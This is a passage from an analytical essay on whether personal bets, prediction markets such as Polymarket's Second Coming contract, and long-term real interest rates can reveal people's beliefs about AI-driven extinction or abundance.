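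Zach Stein-Perlman, who commented on the bet with Grilo, argued that Colbourn could have borrowed €10,000 elsewhere and repaid about €15,000 in four years. Colbourn replied that the loans open to him might not be much cheaper, since he could borrow against his cryptocurrency at about 10% a year but the rate might rise above 15%. At a steady 10%, €10,000 would have grown to about €14,200 by the time he owes Grilo €20,000 plus inflation. Part of the difference pays for avoiding that uncertainty and keeping his collateral free, and part, by his own account, pays for publicity. Another commenter thought it slightly bad to present a bet as a financial judgement while hoping to make up the loss in publicity for one's cause.

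### Should pessimists borrow heavily?

Caplan ended his 2026 post by saying that he had never met an AI pessimist who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the final years. He thought pessimists who took their own view seriously would obviously do so. If he is right, their ordinary debts are better evidence of what they believe than a $500 bet.

Many of them can't borrow on good terms. Colbourn said banks wouldn't lend to him because he had no stable income, even though he owned property and other investments. Stein-Perlman suggested that people with investments could borrow through them instead, by selling half and using borrowed money to keep the same amount in the market. Colbourn answered that a 50% fall in prices could then force them to sell.

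A borrower who means to repay a loan also has less freedom to spend it than it seems. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and thinks catastrophe is very likely if anyone builds artificial general intelligence soon, makes this point in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*. Someone who borrows money due in 2033 has to start preparing now to repay it, in case no catastrophe has happened by then. A pessimist with savings could spend those instead of borrowing.

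The possibility of having to repay the loan also limits how much someone should borrow. Suppose a person with log utility would otherwise spend $50,000 this year and $50,000 in the year the debt falls due, and ignores the years between. On Caplan's terms, she repays two dollars for every dollar borrowed, so she should borrow nothing if she thinks the chance of doom is 50%. At 70% she should borrow about $7,700, and at 99% about $24,000, which would leave her almost nothing to live on in the repayment year if the world survived. If total interest were only 20%, she should borrow about $20,500 at a 70% chance of doom. Caplan's argument is therefore strong against people who are nearly certain of doom or can borrow cheaply, but weak against someone who thinks the chance is about 50% and faces terms like his.

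Someone betting on doom needs to be certain of the date as much as the outcome. *You can't really bet on doom*, a LessWrong essay that answers Caplan, describes a pessimist who bets on a collapse by 2030, loses during a boom, and then dies in a collapse in 2032. As Mowshowitz understood him, Yudkowsky thought that artificial general intelligence could come very soon and seemed inevitable by 2050 unless civilisation collapsed first. Even someone who believed this, and expected almost certain death to follow, would have a large chance of having to repay a ten-year loan, perhaps just when money could make the most difference.

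Pessimists may also have little use for extra money now. Mowshowitz thinks living as if there were no tomorrow is fun for a day or perhaps a month, but not for years. If a pessimist mainly wants humanity to survive, a few years of greater comfort do little to help. A commenter on *You can't really bet on doom* argued that even someone who thinks the universe has a 95% chance of vanishing overnight should plan for the other 5%, in which retirement savings are still useful.

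The essay also cites research on people who learn that they will soon die. Apart from medical costs, they change their finances surprisingly little, with moderate effects on gifts, investments and how fast they spend their savings. If people with a fatal diagnosis rarely go on a spending spree, the absence of one among AI pessimists is weak evidence that they don't believe what they say. (It is still some evidence, since the dying may partly deny their prognosis, and AI pessimists may do the same.)

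Mowshowitz advises against debt, with one exception for mortgages, which offer long terms at fixed and often low rates. In 2021 he took out a 30-year mortgage at 2.5%. He writes in *On AI and interest rates* that the loan was so cheap he would have wanted it anyway, and that AI only made him keener to get it and to borrow more.

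## A market on the Second Coming, and what paying interest on stakes repairs

Two people set the price of a private bet once, and may choose it for publicity, while many traders move the price in a public market every day. Polymarket's contract on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025 came close to a public bet on the end of the world, although hardly anyone trading it seems to have thought the event possible. That makes its price useful, because it had to reflect something other than the event's probability.

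### Three cents for an event nobody expects

Traders had wagered more than $100,000 on the contract within three days of its opening, Eric Neyman reported in *Will Jesus Christ return in an election year* (2025). The price of Yes had reached 5 cents before settling at about 3 cents. It was 3.3 cents in May and 2 cents in mid-July, when volume was above $763,000, according to BitPinas' *Will Jesus Christ Return in 2025?* (2025). Bloomberg's *Bet Against Christ's Return Pays 5.5% Annual Gain on Polymarket* (2026) reported that people had bet about $3.3 million by the end of the year, most of it on No.

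Suppose a trader is certain that Christ won't return and can earn 4% a year elsewhere. A dollar a year from now is worth about 96 cents to her (1 ÷ 1.04), so she won't pay more than that for No. One Yes and one No together always cost $1 on Polymarket. So if everyone thinks as she does, Yes stays near 4 cents, provided somebody is willing to hold it. Gebele and Matthes, who open their study with this contract, describe No as trading around 96 cents for months.

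According to Neyman, anyone who wanted to push the price of Yes down to 1 cent would have had to lock up more than $1 million until the end of the year for a profit of about $13,000. The same money in Treasury bonds would have earned several times as much.

If this explanation is right, Yes should get cheaper as the date approaches, because traders need less compensation for waiting. Polymarket's next contract, on a return before 2027, provides a few more prices to check this against. *When Derivatives Distort The Odds On Polymarket, Fake News Follows* (Edelstein, 2026) reports that Yes hovered around 2.5 cents early in 2026, while Gizmodo's *Checking in on Polymarket* (2026) puts it nearer 3. On 12 June 2026, CryptoSlate's *Will Jesus Christ return before 2027?* listed No at 98 cents.

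| Date | Time left | Yes at 4% interest and zero probability | Reported price of Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | 9 months | 2.9 cents | about 3 cents |
| May 2025 | 7.5 months | 2.4 cents | 3.3 cents |
| Mid-July 2025 | 5.5 months | 1.8 cents | 2 cents |
| January 2026 | 11.5 months | 3.7 cents | 2.5 to 3 cents |
| June 2026 | 6.5 months | 2.1 cents | about 2 cents |

The fit is decent for a single interest rate, but it misses by as much as a cent. That hardly matters for an election priced at 50 cents, but it is a 100% error for a catastrophe with a true probability of 1%, and the cost of waiting adds another two or three cents.

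The price can also move for reasons unrelated to waiting. In early February 2026 Polymarket opened a side market on whether the price of the 2026 contract would be above 5 cents on 17 February. People who had bet that it would be started buying Yes in the main market, and its price rose from about 2.5 cents to a peak of 4.7 on 10 February. The side market attracted more than $665,000 in trades and paid nothing to those who had bet on the rise. Polymarket advertised the rise on social media, but Rajiv Sethi, an economist at Barnard College whom Edelstein quotes, said the price movements had nothing to do with gathering information.

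By June the 2026 contract had a trading volume of $63.7 million, which counts the same contracts each time they change hands. The sum at stake was much smaller. CryptoSlate put the open interest, the value of the contracts outstanding, at only $1.83 million.

### Who buys Yes?

The cost of waiting explains why nobody bids No up to $1, but not why anybody buys Yes, which Neyman found more puzzling. He considered three simple explanations but found none convincing: that buyers believe in an imminent return, that they are joking, or that they hope Polymarket will settle the contract wrongly.

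His friend Jesse Richardson, who trades on Polymarket, suggested a fourth. A Yes buyer may be betting that No holders will later need their cash. Suppose a trader pays 97 cents for No in the spring. In November, contracts on Zohran Mamdani winning the New York mayoral election cost 70 cents, and the trader thinks his chance is 85%. If the trader sells No for 95 cents and puts the money into Mamdani contracts, he expects to end up with about $1.15, compared with the $1 he would get by waiting. The Yes buyer who paid 3 cents in the spring can now sell for 5 and make a profit, even though neither of them doubted that the answer was No.

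This trade is a bet on the time value of money, which is what money could earn or do elsewhere while it is tied up in a bet. Neyman gave an example of it working. In safe Republican states such as Kentucky, Kamala Harris's price rose from around 0.3 cents in late October 2024 to about 1.5 cents on election day, because people who had bet against her wanted their money for other election bets. Neyman put her true chance in Kentucky at 0.1%. In June, the Democrats had traded at 6.5 cents there when their real chance was more like 1%, so traders were passing up a fairly safe return of about 16% a year to keep their cash free.

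He guessed that a contract on a return in 2024 would have traded at around 5 cents in the spring of that year, and joked that Christ would probably return in an election year. The early price of the 2026 contract was no higher than that of the 2025 contract, even though the United States had midterm elections in 2026. This is a weak test of his guess, since presidential elections draw far more betting than midterms.

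One reader objected that a Yes share loses value as the deadline approaches. If the interest rate stays at 4%, a Yes bought for 3 cents in the spring will be worth 0.3 cents at the start of December. The buyer profits only if the demand for cash rises faster than the waiting time shrinks. In Neyman's Mamdani example, Yes trades at 5 cents with two months left, so No holders who sell give up a return of about 36% a year. Traders short of cash just before an election may accept that, but the Yes buyer has to sell at that time to profit.

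Another reader asked why she wouldn't bet against bonds, which also pays off when interest rates rise. Neyman answered that money on Polymarket had its own interest rate. Getting funds in required cryptocurrency and took a few days, while good trades could disappear within minutes, and the platform was closed to Americans at the time. Gebele and Matthes found some support for this. The returns implied by near-certain Polymarket contracts correlated at about 0.37 with lending rates on AAVE, a cryptocurrency lending service, but only weakly with the two-year Treasury yield.

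Other readers thought Neyman had dismissed the simple answers too quickly. Several people had spent only hundreds of dollars on Yes, so they may have been betting as a joke. Readers also suggested that the market could settle wrongly, as a market on a minerals deal with Ukraine had when it paid Yes although no deal had happened. Neyman replied that Polymarket would overrule such a result on the Second Coming to protect its reputation.

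A reader also described Polymarket's rewards for traders who keep offers open. When a price is below 10 cents or above 90 cents, traders must post offers both to buy and to sell to qualify, so they may bid for Yes even if they think it is worthless. A leading user of the forecasting site Manifold, who said he knew the largest Yes holders, thought these rewards and the time value of money were both part of the explanation.

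Polymarket could have learned more about the demand for cash from a contract unrelated to the Second Coming. Neyman proposed one that is certain to resolve No at the end of the year. Its Yes side will trade above zero as long as traders disagree about how much they will want cash later. That price would help correct the prices of markets on rare disasters with the same closing date, because they include much the same cost of waiting.

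### Paying interest on the stake

The obvious repair is to pay traders interest while they wait. Kalshi started doing so in October 2024, when it announced interest of 4.05% a year on both cash and open positions. Its help page now lists a lower rate of 3.50%, on cash and on positions in every market, for users in the United States who keep an average balance of at least $250. The interest accrues daily on the value of the account at the last traded prices.

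Polymarket followed more selectively in September 2025. It pays a "holding reward" of 4.00% a year from its own treasury. Its documentation lists 13 eligible events, including the 2028 presidential election, the 2026 midterms, a ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine, and the departure from office of Putin, Xi and several other leaders, but not the Second Coming.

If stakes earned interest at Kalshi's rate, the trader who can earn 4% elsewhere would pay up to 99.5 cents for a No share that is certain to pay out in a year, so the price of Yes would fall from nearly 4 cents to half a cent. A trader who could earn 10% elsewhere would still pay only 94 cents. Interest fully offsets the cost of waiting only for traders whose best alternative pays the same rate.

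Maresca tested the effect of paying interest in simulated markets because no contract lasting several years had yet resolved under the new policies. In each market, ten AI traders, all using the language model GPT-5.2, started with $10,000 each and some private evidence about an event whose true probability was 5% or 95%. They traded for ten rounds and put their remaining cash into a safe asset or a risky one. Maresca ran 400 markets, varying whether the event was four days or two years away and whether positions earned interest.

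The longer wait raised the pricing error by an average of only 0.72 percentage points, when theory had predicted about 6. Paying interest on stakes removed 83% of that increase. It had a larger effect on participation. In the two-year markets, traders put 17% of their wealth into contracts without interest and 62% with it, compared with 75% in the four-day markets. These traders knew exactly what their alternatives paid and didn't gamble for fun, so the result is better evidence about the mechanism than about the size of the error on a real platform.

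Evidence from real markets is similar but harder to interpret. Gebele and Matthes found near-certain contracts on Kalshi closer to $1 than comparable ones on Polymarket at most distances from settlement. The two platforms also differ in their users, fees and rules, so interest may not be the reason. Gebele and Matthes also point out that rewarding only some markets could make prices worse in the others. A trader can hold both Yes and No on a rewarded event, which together are worth $1 whatever happens, and collect 4% at little risk. He may then demand more than 4% from contracts without a reward. They could not yet see this effect clearly in the data.

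Platforms can also reduce the cost by releasing part of the stake early. Suppose an election has candidates A, B and C. Someone who holds No on A and No on B will receive $1 if A or B wins and $2 if C wins. This is the same as holding $1 in cash plus a Yes on C, so the platform can pay out the dollar immediately. Polymarket does this in some markets with several outcomes. Suppose a lone No would trade at 96 cents because of the wait. With five candidates, four of whom have no realistic chance, the same arithmetic puts the No on each of those four at about 99 cents. Gebele and Matthes found that prices in such markets were closer to $1, and more so when there were more outcomes.

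One reader of Neyman's post suggested denominating the bets in an index of shares, so that a winner receives shares instead of dollars. Another preferred Treasury bills, with the platform investing all stakes and paying the winner the accumulated interest. A trader who wanted more risk could then borrow and buy shares separately.

A contract's price can depend on the unit it pays in. Suppose an event has a 50% chance, and a share will be worth $200 if it happens and $100 if it doesn't. A contract that pays one share if the event happens is worth $100 on average, and a share is worth $150 on average. Ignoring interest and risk, the contract should cost two thirds of a share. A contract that pays one Treasury bill instead should cost half a bill. Transformative AI might well move share prices that much, and one reader thought it would be fascinating to see whether its odds differed between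 markets in shares and in Treasury bills.

Another reader blamed the rule that the Yes and No prices must add up to $1. One share of each will together pay $1 at the end of the year, so today the pair should cost only as much as any other promise of a dollar on that date, say 96 cents. If the two prices could add up to that amount, their ratio would give the true odds.

### What interest removes along with the discount

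That reader's suggestion is close to right for elections, but applying it to extinction has an awkward consequence. This follows from a short argument in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025), a study of bond yields around the release of AI models.

Let M be the stochastic discount factor, or the weight on a dollar, in each possible future at some date. Let Y be what an asset pays in that future. The price of the asset is the average of M × Y over all futures:

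V(Y) = E[M × Y]

If people are extinct, M is zero. Andrews and Farboodi add that it could also be zero in a world so rich that nobody lacks anything. Let Z be the chance that M is above zero, meaning that money still has some use. Futures where M is zero add nothing to the average, so:

V(Y) = Z × E[M × Y, given M > 0]

A second asset with the payment Y′ on the same date has the same Z in its price. When one price is divided by the other, Z cancels:

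V(Y) ÷ V(Y′) = E[M × Y, given M > 0] ÷ E[M × Y′, given M > 0]

The right-hand side doesn't depend on how likely extinction is. Andrews and Farboodi use the result as a diagnostic. If the ratio of two prices for the same date changes, the cause can't be a change in the chance that money becomes worthless.

Suppose the first asset pays $1 if some event happens, and the second is a bond that pays $1 regardless. If a dollar is worth the same on average in surviving futures with and without the event, the ratio of the first price to the second is the probability of the event given that money still has value. If we ignore the possibility that abundance makes money worthless, this is the probability of the event given survival.

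A prediction market that pays the bond's rate of interest on stakes does this division automatically. Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening given that the world survives. If survival is certain, a bond paying $1 next year costs 97 cents today, and a promise of $1 if the event happens costs 48.5 cents. If the chance of extinction is 10%, both prices fall by a tenth, to 87.3 and 43.65 cents. The interest-bearing contract costs 50 cents in either case.

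Paying interest on stakes in the Second Coming market would remove information about extinction risk from the price of No. If the Second Coming is impossible, No is a survival contract, because it pays $1 whenever the world is still running at the end of the year. (If the event did happen, one reader observed, people would probably stop using money, so even a correct bet on Yes might never pay.) Without interest, the 4-cent gap between the price of No and $1 could include some compensation for the risk of extinction as well as compensation for waiting. With interest at the bond rate, No costs $1 whether traders think the world is safe or doomed, because the interest compensates them for both the risk and the wait.

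So the better a market handles ordinary long-dated questions, the less information its prices contain about the end of the world. The result applies to any two assets whose payments are useless after a catastrophe. It does not apply to Robin Hanson's proposed refuge tickets, because a place in a shelter may be most valuable in futures where money is worthless.

### Comparing the market with an independent forecast

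The earlier die example, with a 1 now standing for extinction, shows how large the effect can be. With no impatience, a bond that pays $1 on any other roll costs 83.3 cents, and a promise of $1 on a 4, 5 or 6 costs 50 cents. The interest-bearing contract on a 4, 5 or 6 is therefore priced at 50/83.3, or 60 cents, although the event has a 50% chance.

This suggests working backwards. If a forecaster who isn't affected by the market puts the event at 50% and the market price is 60 cents, perhaps the gap reveals the risk. When the event never accompanies extinction, the price equals the forecast divided by the survival probability, and so:

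risk = 1 − forecast ÷ price = 1 − 0.50 ÷ 0.60 = 1/6

That is the right answer for the die alone, but it is too low if there is also a 10% chance that everyone dies whatever the die shows. The bond then costs 75 cents and the promise 45 cents, so the ratio is still 60%. Total risk has risen from 17% to 25%, but the market price and the forecast are unchanged, so the calculation still gives 1/6.

To include such cases, let a be the chance of extinction given that the event happens. Then:

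risk = 1 − (forecast ÷ price) × (1 − a)

With the same price and forecast, the risk is 17% if a is zero, 25% if a is 10% and 58% if a is 50%. The simple formula therefore gives a minimum for the risk. When the price is below the forecast, the same calculation on the No side gives a minimum. If the price equals the forecast, the minimum is zero, and the event may be unrelated to extinction. The price in a market on next year's football champion would match a perfect forecaster's probability even if the world had a 90% chance of ending first.

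Finding the forecaster is harder than doing the algebra. A forecaster who is rewarded for accuracy after the event faces the same problem as a trader, since nobody will pay the reward if humanity is gone. They can expect to earn the most by reporting the probability given survival, which is 60%. The forecaster therefore has to report the unconditional probability without the usual reward for accuracy.

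A good track record cannot identify such a person either. Suppose many worlds each roll the die once. In the worlds with survivors, the die landed on 4, 5 or 6 in 60% of cases. The survivors will find that the market was perfectly accurate and that the forecaster's 50% was too low. If they use this evidence to correct the forecast to 60%, it will match the market price, and they will no longer be able to infer the risk of extinction from the difference between the two.

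The question also needs a rule for worlds that end early. Under the formula, the forecaster must count a world that ends before the event happens as one where it doesn't happen. If everyone dies in 2028, for example, a law that hadn't passed by then counts as not passed by 2030. A forecaster who leaves out such worlds is estimating the same probability that the market price reflects.

### Small risks disappear in the noise

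Even an ideal forecaster would have to be extremely precise. The table shows results for an event that has a true chance of 50% and never accompanies extinction, assuming that the market price is exactly right and the forecast is two percentage points too high or too low.

| True risk | Market price | Risk inferred from a forecast of 48% | Risk inferred from a forecast of 52% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16.7% | 60.0 cents | 20.0% | 13.3% |
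| 10% | 55.6 cents | 13.6% | 6.4% |
| 3% | 51.5 cents | 6.9% | −0.9% |
| 1% | 50.5 cents | 5.0% | −3.0% |
| 0.1% | 50.05 cents | 4.1% | −3.9% |

An error of two points is tolerable when the risk is one in six, but when the risk is 1%, the inferred figure could be five times too high or negative. A risk of 0.1% a year would matter enormously over a century, but it moves the price in this market by only a twentieth of a cent.

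Real errors are often larger than two percentage points. Maresca reports that in Page and Clemen's transaction data from the defunct exchange Intrade, prices of 20 and 80 cents were biased by between 4.7 and 10.9 points in markets with more than 100 days to run. One of Neyman's readers concluded from the Second Coming market that any movement within four points on Polymarket was noise.

Averaging across many markets could make the estimate more precise, but only if each event had a known relation to extinction and the errors were independent. Suppose each comparison of a price near 50 cents with a forecast has an independent error of five points. Each comparison then gives the risk with an error of about ten points, and averaging 400 of them would reduce this to half a point, just enough to detect a risk of 1%. But if forecasters were consistently half a point too high, the estimate would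 be off by about one point, however many markets were included.

The estimate is more precise for likelier events. An error of one point in the forecast changes the inferred risk by about ten points when the price is 10 cents, two when it is 50, and one when it is 95. The extreme case is a contract on humanity's survival. If it pays interest, it costs $1 and the inferred risk is one minus the forecast, so the market contributes nothing and the estimate is just the forecaster's opinion about extinction.

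The formula is also wrong when money is worth more in some surviving worlds than in others. Suppose a war has a 10% chance given survival, and a dollar is worth 20% more to traders if the war happens. The price would be 0.12 ÷ (0.12 + 0.90), or about 11.8 cents. With an accurate forecast of 10%, the formula would then give an extinction risk of 15% even if the true risk were zero.

### Betting on a moratorium

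People worried about AI have started to discuss bets of this kind. Caplan and the economist Tyler Cowen had challenged AI pessimists to bet on their beliefs. In 2026 a forum user responded by proposing that pessimists bet that policies that would make survival more likely will be adopted, such as a federal moratorium on new data centres before 2030, an agreement between the United States and China, or a federal AI safety law. A pessimist would then collect his winnings in a world where he can spend them, and would lose money only in a world where he expects to die sooner anyway.

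Suppose a pessimist thinks a moratorium has a 10% chance of happening, and that the chance of extinction by 2030 is 10% with a moratorium and 50% without one. He puts the overall chance of survival at 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.50, or 54%. Given survival, the chance of a moratorium is 0.09 ÷ 0.54, so an interest-bearing Yes is worth 16.7 cents to him. An optimist who agrees about the moratorium but sees no danger of extinction values it at 10 cents. Both would trade at any price in between, even though they disagree only about extinction.

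This works only if the pessimist would otherwise save the money, or can borrow it and repay after the date. Savings are also useless after extinction, so he loses nothing more by betting them if everyone dies. If he would otherwise spend the money now, he should count only the 9% of futures in which a moratorium passes and he is alive. Yes is then worth at most 9 cents to him, which is less than it is worth to the optimist. A pessimist who took Caplan's advice to spend freely before the end would therefore have no reason to buy Yes from the optimist.

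The direction of the effect is uncertain too. A moratorium might reduce the danger, but it might also pass mainly if something has gone badly wrong and frightened Congress. If the chance of extinction is 64% with a moratorium and 44% without, overall risk is 46%, as before, but Yes is worth 6.7 cents instead of 16.7. To interpret the price, an observer would have to know how moratoria and extinction are correlated, and someone who knew that would already know a good deal about the risk.

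In the discussion, one participant argued that, to someone who wants to spend it on reducing the danger, money is worth most when a decent policy passes or narrowly fails. It is worth little if no policy comes close to passing, because the cause is lost, or if excellent policies pass, because the work is done. The proposer had been thinking of ordinary spending, which is possible in any world that survives. Another participant added that money might matter much less if the pause gave researchers time to build a superintelligence that served everyone. A pessimist can therefore be sure of his probabilities but not know which side of the bet to take.

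Somebody also asked whether one could derive a general estimate of doom by tracking how biased the prices in many such markets turned out to be. This would fail because, as with the survivors of the die, the prices would look unbiased to everyone left to track them. The prices have to be compared with forecasts made beforehand, and the gaps may be tiny. Another forum writer estimated in 2025 that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, by cutting off the supply of advanced chips, might reduce that year's risk of extinction from 3% to 0.2%. On those figures, a contract on an invasion should rise from 9 cents to about 9.3.

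Betting on a policy can also affect whether it is adopted. As a critic of the idea pointed out, a $100 bet on a moratorium gives the pessimist another reason to campaign for one. But whoever takes the other side stands to win that $100 if there is no moratorium, which gives them a reason to stop it. The pessimist also can't spend the stake on the campaign until the market settles.

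## Long-term real interest rates as a forecast of extinction or abundance

Long-term government bonds are also survival contracts, and they trade in a far larger market than anything on Polymarket or Kalshi. Private investors held about $17 trillion of US Treasury debt in early 2023, according to Chow, Halperin and Mazlish. In January of that year, the three argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that bond prices could be used to forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

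Chow and colleagues reasoned that the best and worst outcomes of AI would both discourage saving. People who expect AI to kill everyone have no reason to save, and those who expect it to make everyone rich have little reason to, because they would need the money less later than now. Both groups lend less and borrow more, so the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) has to rise until enough people are willing to lend. Long-term real rates were low at the time, so Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for several decades or investors were making an enormous mistake.

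Chow, Halperin and Mazlish expanded the argument into a paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). The June 2026 version keeps the central claim, as Andrews and Farboodi describe it, with the qualification that rates may fall if AI makes future incomes less certain, because people may save more as a precaution.

### How impatience, danger and growth set the rate

Suppose someone can spend a dollar now or buy a bond that repays 1 + r dollars next year, after inflation. Let u₀ be what an extra dollar is worth to her now, and u₁ what it will be worth on average next year if the world survives. She counts next year's dollar for less because she is impatient, at a rate of ρ a year, and because there is a chance h that next year never comes. Spending and saving are equally attractive when:

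u₀ = (1 + r) × (1 − h) × u₁ ÷ (1 + ρ)

If the bond paid more than this, people would rush to lend and drive the rate down. If it paid less, too few would lend. So the rate settles where:

1 + r = (1 + ρ) ÷ (1 − h) × u₀ ÷ u₁

Growth enters through the last ratio, since an extra dollar matters less to a richer person. Economists often assume that each 1% rise in income lowers the value of an extra dollar by about θ%, where θ measures the curvature of utility. (Log utility has a θ of 1.) If income is certain to grow at a rate g, then u₀ ÷ u₁ is (1 + g)^θ. When the rates are small, the multiplications are close to a sum:

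r ≈ ρ + h + θg

Without the hazard rate h, this is the Ramsey rule of economics textbooks.

Uncertainty about growth lowers the rate. Suppose a person with log utility thinks her income next year is equally likely to be 50% higher or 50% lower. An extra dollar would be worth two thirds as much as today in the good case and twice as much in the bad one, or 1.33 times as much on average. Her average income hasn't changed, but she now wants to save. If the logarithm of income growth follows a bell curve with mean g and variance v, the full equation is:

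r ≈ ρ + h + θg − ½θ²v

With a θ of 2, the last term is less than 0.1 percentage points if growth typically varies by two points a year. If growth varies by ten points, the term is two points, as large as many of the risks an observer would like to detect.

### Doom and abundance have the same effect

In their main example, Chow and colleagues set impatience at 1% a year and θ at 1, and leave out extinction and uncertainty. Growth of 2% then gives a real interest rate of 3%. If AI raised growth to 30%, the rate would be 31%. Real rates in their data had never gone above 5%.

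A high rate would show that something unusual was happening, but not whether it was good or bad. This table gives three explanations for a real rate of 6%, assuming θ = 1 and no uncertainty.

| Explanation | Impatience | Hazard rate | Growth | Chance of surviving 30 years | Income after 30 years, if people survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance | 1% | 0% | 5% | 100% | 4.5 times today's |
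| Danger | 1% | 3% | 2% | 41% | 1.8 times today's |
| Impatience | 4% | 0% | 2% | 100% | 1.8 times today's |

Chow and colleagues also built a model in which the timing and outcome of transformative AI are uncertain. The yearly chance of its arrival starts at 2% and rises to 4%, for a total of about 45% by 2043. When it arrives, there is a 15% chance that everyone dies and an 85% chance that growth jumps from 1.8% to 30% a year. The model gives a 30-year real rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.8% if transformative AI never comes.

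Raising the chance that AI kills everyone from 0% to 100% increases the 30-year rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%, because a bond's payout would be worth little to its buyer in either case. After ten years of 30% annual growth, people would be nearly 14 times richer, so with log utility an extra dollar would be worth about a fourteenth of what it is worth today, compared with nothing after extinction.

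In the model, the 30-year rate therefore rises by roughly the yearly chance that money stops mattering, whether through utopia or extinction. A 50% chance within five years is a hazard rate of about 13.9% a year, and the model adds 13 percentage points to the rate. A 50% chance within ten years is a hazard rate of 6.9%, and the model adds 6.5 points. A 20% chance by 2043 adds 1.1 points, and a 10% chance adds 0.5.

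### What a low rate rules out

The 30-year real interest rate in the United States rose from below zero in March 2022 to 1.6% at the end of that year. In an interview recorded on 31 March 2026, Basil Halperin put the rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but still within the historical range (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026).

A long-term real interest rate might seem to limit the extinction risk investors perceive, since the hazard rate is only one part of it. The table gives the highest chance of extinction within 30 years that is consistent with a real rate of 2.75%, assuming θ is 1 and there is no uncertainty about growth.

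| Impatience | If investors expect no growth | If investors expect 1.8% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 56% | 25% |
| 1% | 41% | none |
| 2% | 20% | none |

"None" means that impatience and growth alone give a rate above 2.75%. This includes Chow and colleagues' combination of 1% impatience and 1.8% growth, so on their assumptions investors see no danger. But at the end of 2022 the same assumptions predicted a rate 1.2 points above the actual one, even with no chance of transformative AI. Chow and colleagues call this a known problem with simple models, which leave out precautionary saving among other things. If precautionary saving lowers the rate by two points, their assumptions are consistent with investors seeing a 44% chance of extinction within 30 years.

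The missing terms can be that large. In autumn 2021 Britain sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real rate of −2.4%. Even if the buyers were perfectly patient, expected no growth and saw no danger, those factors would only bring the rate down to zero, so something else must have lowered it by at least 2.4 points.

Chow and colleagues argue that the level of the rate matters less than the three percentage points that their AI forecasts would add to it. To measure that increase, an observer needs to know what the rate would be if nobody expected transformative AI. If it would be 0.5%, the March 2026 rate is 2.25 points higher, which in their model falls between the effects of a 20% and a 45% chance of transformative AI within about two decades. If it would be 2.8%, there is no increase to explain. Hanson's objection to Yudkowsky's gold bet, that the bet would only recover interest rates,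 also applies here.

Comparing rates over time would help if impatience and everything else stayed the same. In "Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?", Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) study the natural rate of interest, the short-term real rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed. They measure it as the average short-term rate investors expect five to ten years ahead, after removing the extra return investors want for holding long bonds. Many estimates of the natural rate have risen by about one percentage point since 2020, which is nearly the rise that Chow and colleagues' model gives for a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043.

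But Christensen and Rudebusch find that news about government deficits explains only about a fifth of the rise, and that the rate fell around the release of new AI models. They call the rise a puzzle and suggest it may come from global changes, such as countries investing less of their savings abroad or spending more on clean energy. An ageing population tends to lower rates, and forces like this could hide the effect of a growing fear of extinction.

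Halperin thinks the March figure rules out only a strong belief among investors that growth of 30%, or even 10%, will come soon. He says growth of 5% would be astonishing but hard to detect in interest rates. He also points out that AI companies are borrowing heavily to build data centres, which probably raises rates already, whether or not anyone expects AI to cause extinction.

### Evidence that rates follow growth

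The abundance argument is easier to test than the extinction argument because growth varies between countries and decades. Chow and colleagues compare yields on inflation-linked bonds with economic growth over the following 10, 15 and 20 years, using data from the United States since 1999, Britain since 1985, Australia since 1995 and Canada since 1991. Higher real rates were generally followed by faster growth.

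These bonds avoid a problem in older research, which had to estimate expected inflation from past inflation and could be badly wrong when prices were changing fast. There are still few independent observations, because the 10-year periods overlap and the four economies rise and fall together. Populations also aged and grew more slowly over the same years, which could have lowered both interest rates and economic growth.

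To include more countries, Chow and colleagues used professional 10-year forecasts for 89 countries. They subtracted forecast inflation from the interest rate on ordinary bonds to get a real rate. Where they had the price of insurance against default, they also used it to remove the risk that a government wouldn't pay. They then compared changes in the real rate with changes in forecast growth. When forecasters raised a country's growth forecast by one percentage point, its real rate typically rose 0.2 to 1 point, and the average was 0.53.

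The direction of the effect supports the theory, but its average size is only about half of what the main example assumes. If the same relationship held for enormous changes, a jump in growth from 2% to 30% would raise the real rate by about 15 percentage points, not 28. Growth forecasts also explained at most a tenth of the variation in rate changes. Ordinary movements in rates would swamp the effect of a small change in extinction risk, but they are much less of a problem for detecting 30% growth.

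Other researchers have found a weak or even negative relationship between growth and interest rates. Andrews and Farboodi point out that these studies used shorter-term rates, other measures of inflation, or both. Over a few years, interest rates can affect growth rather than the reverse, since a central bank that raises rates to fight inflation slows the economy. A test of the theory therefore needs long-term rates, which leaves even fewer independent observations.

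### Do people save less when they expect to die?

No one has measured how interest rates respond to the risk of human extinction, because no one knows how that risk has changed over time. Chow and colleagues use studies of people's own life expectancy instead.

A new AIDS treatment reached different parts of Malawi at different times, and people saved more and spent more on education in places where it raised life expectancy. Researchers in a separate experiment there found that many people were too pessimistic about survival. People who were given accurate information then invested more in crops and livestock. In the United States, people who expected to die younger had lower savings rates, even after researchers adjusted for income, cognitive ability and attitudes to risk.

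Two other studies looked only at education. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which reduces life expectancy to around 60, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. In Sri Lanka, deaths in childbirth fell sharply between 1946 and 1953, and each additional year of life expectancy increased years of schooling by about 3%.

The Malawi experiment comes closest to testing the mechanism, since the researchers themselves changed what people believed. But a farmer who buys a goat because she expects to live longer is not lending to anyone, and changes in individual saving need not move an economy's interest rate. Someone who saves mainly for her heirs may also react less to the prospect of her own death than to the prospect of extinction.

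Fear of nuclear war is closer to fear of extinction, but Chow and colleagues describe the evidence inconsistently. They wrote in their forum post that people who saw a higher risk of nuclear conflict during the Cold War saved less. According to the 2023 paper, greater fear was associated with more saving in a survey of 431 Americans in 1990 and in studies of the national saving rate over time, but with less saving in a comparison of 19 OECD countries in the 1980s.

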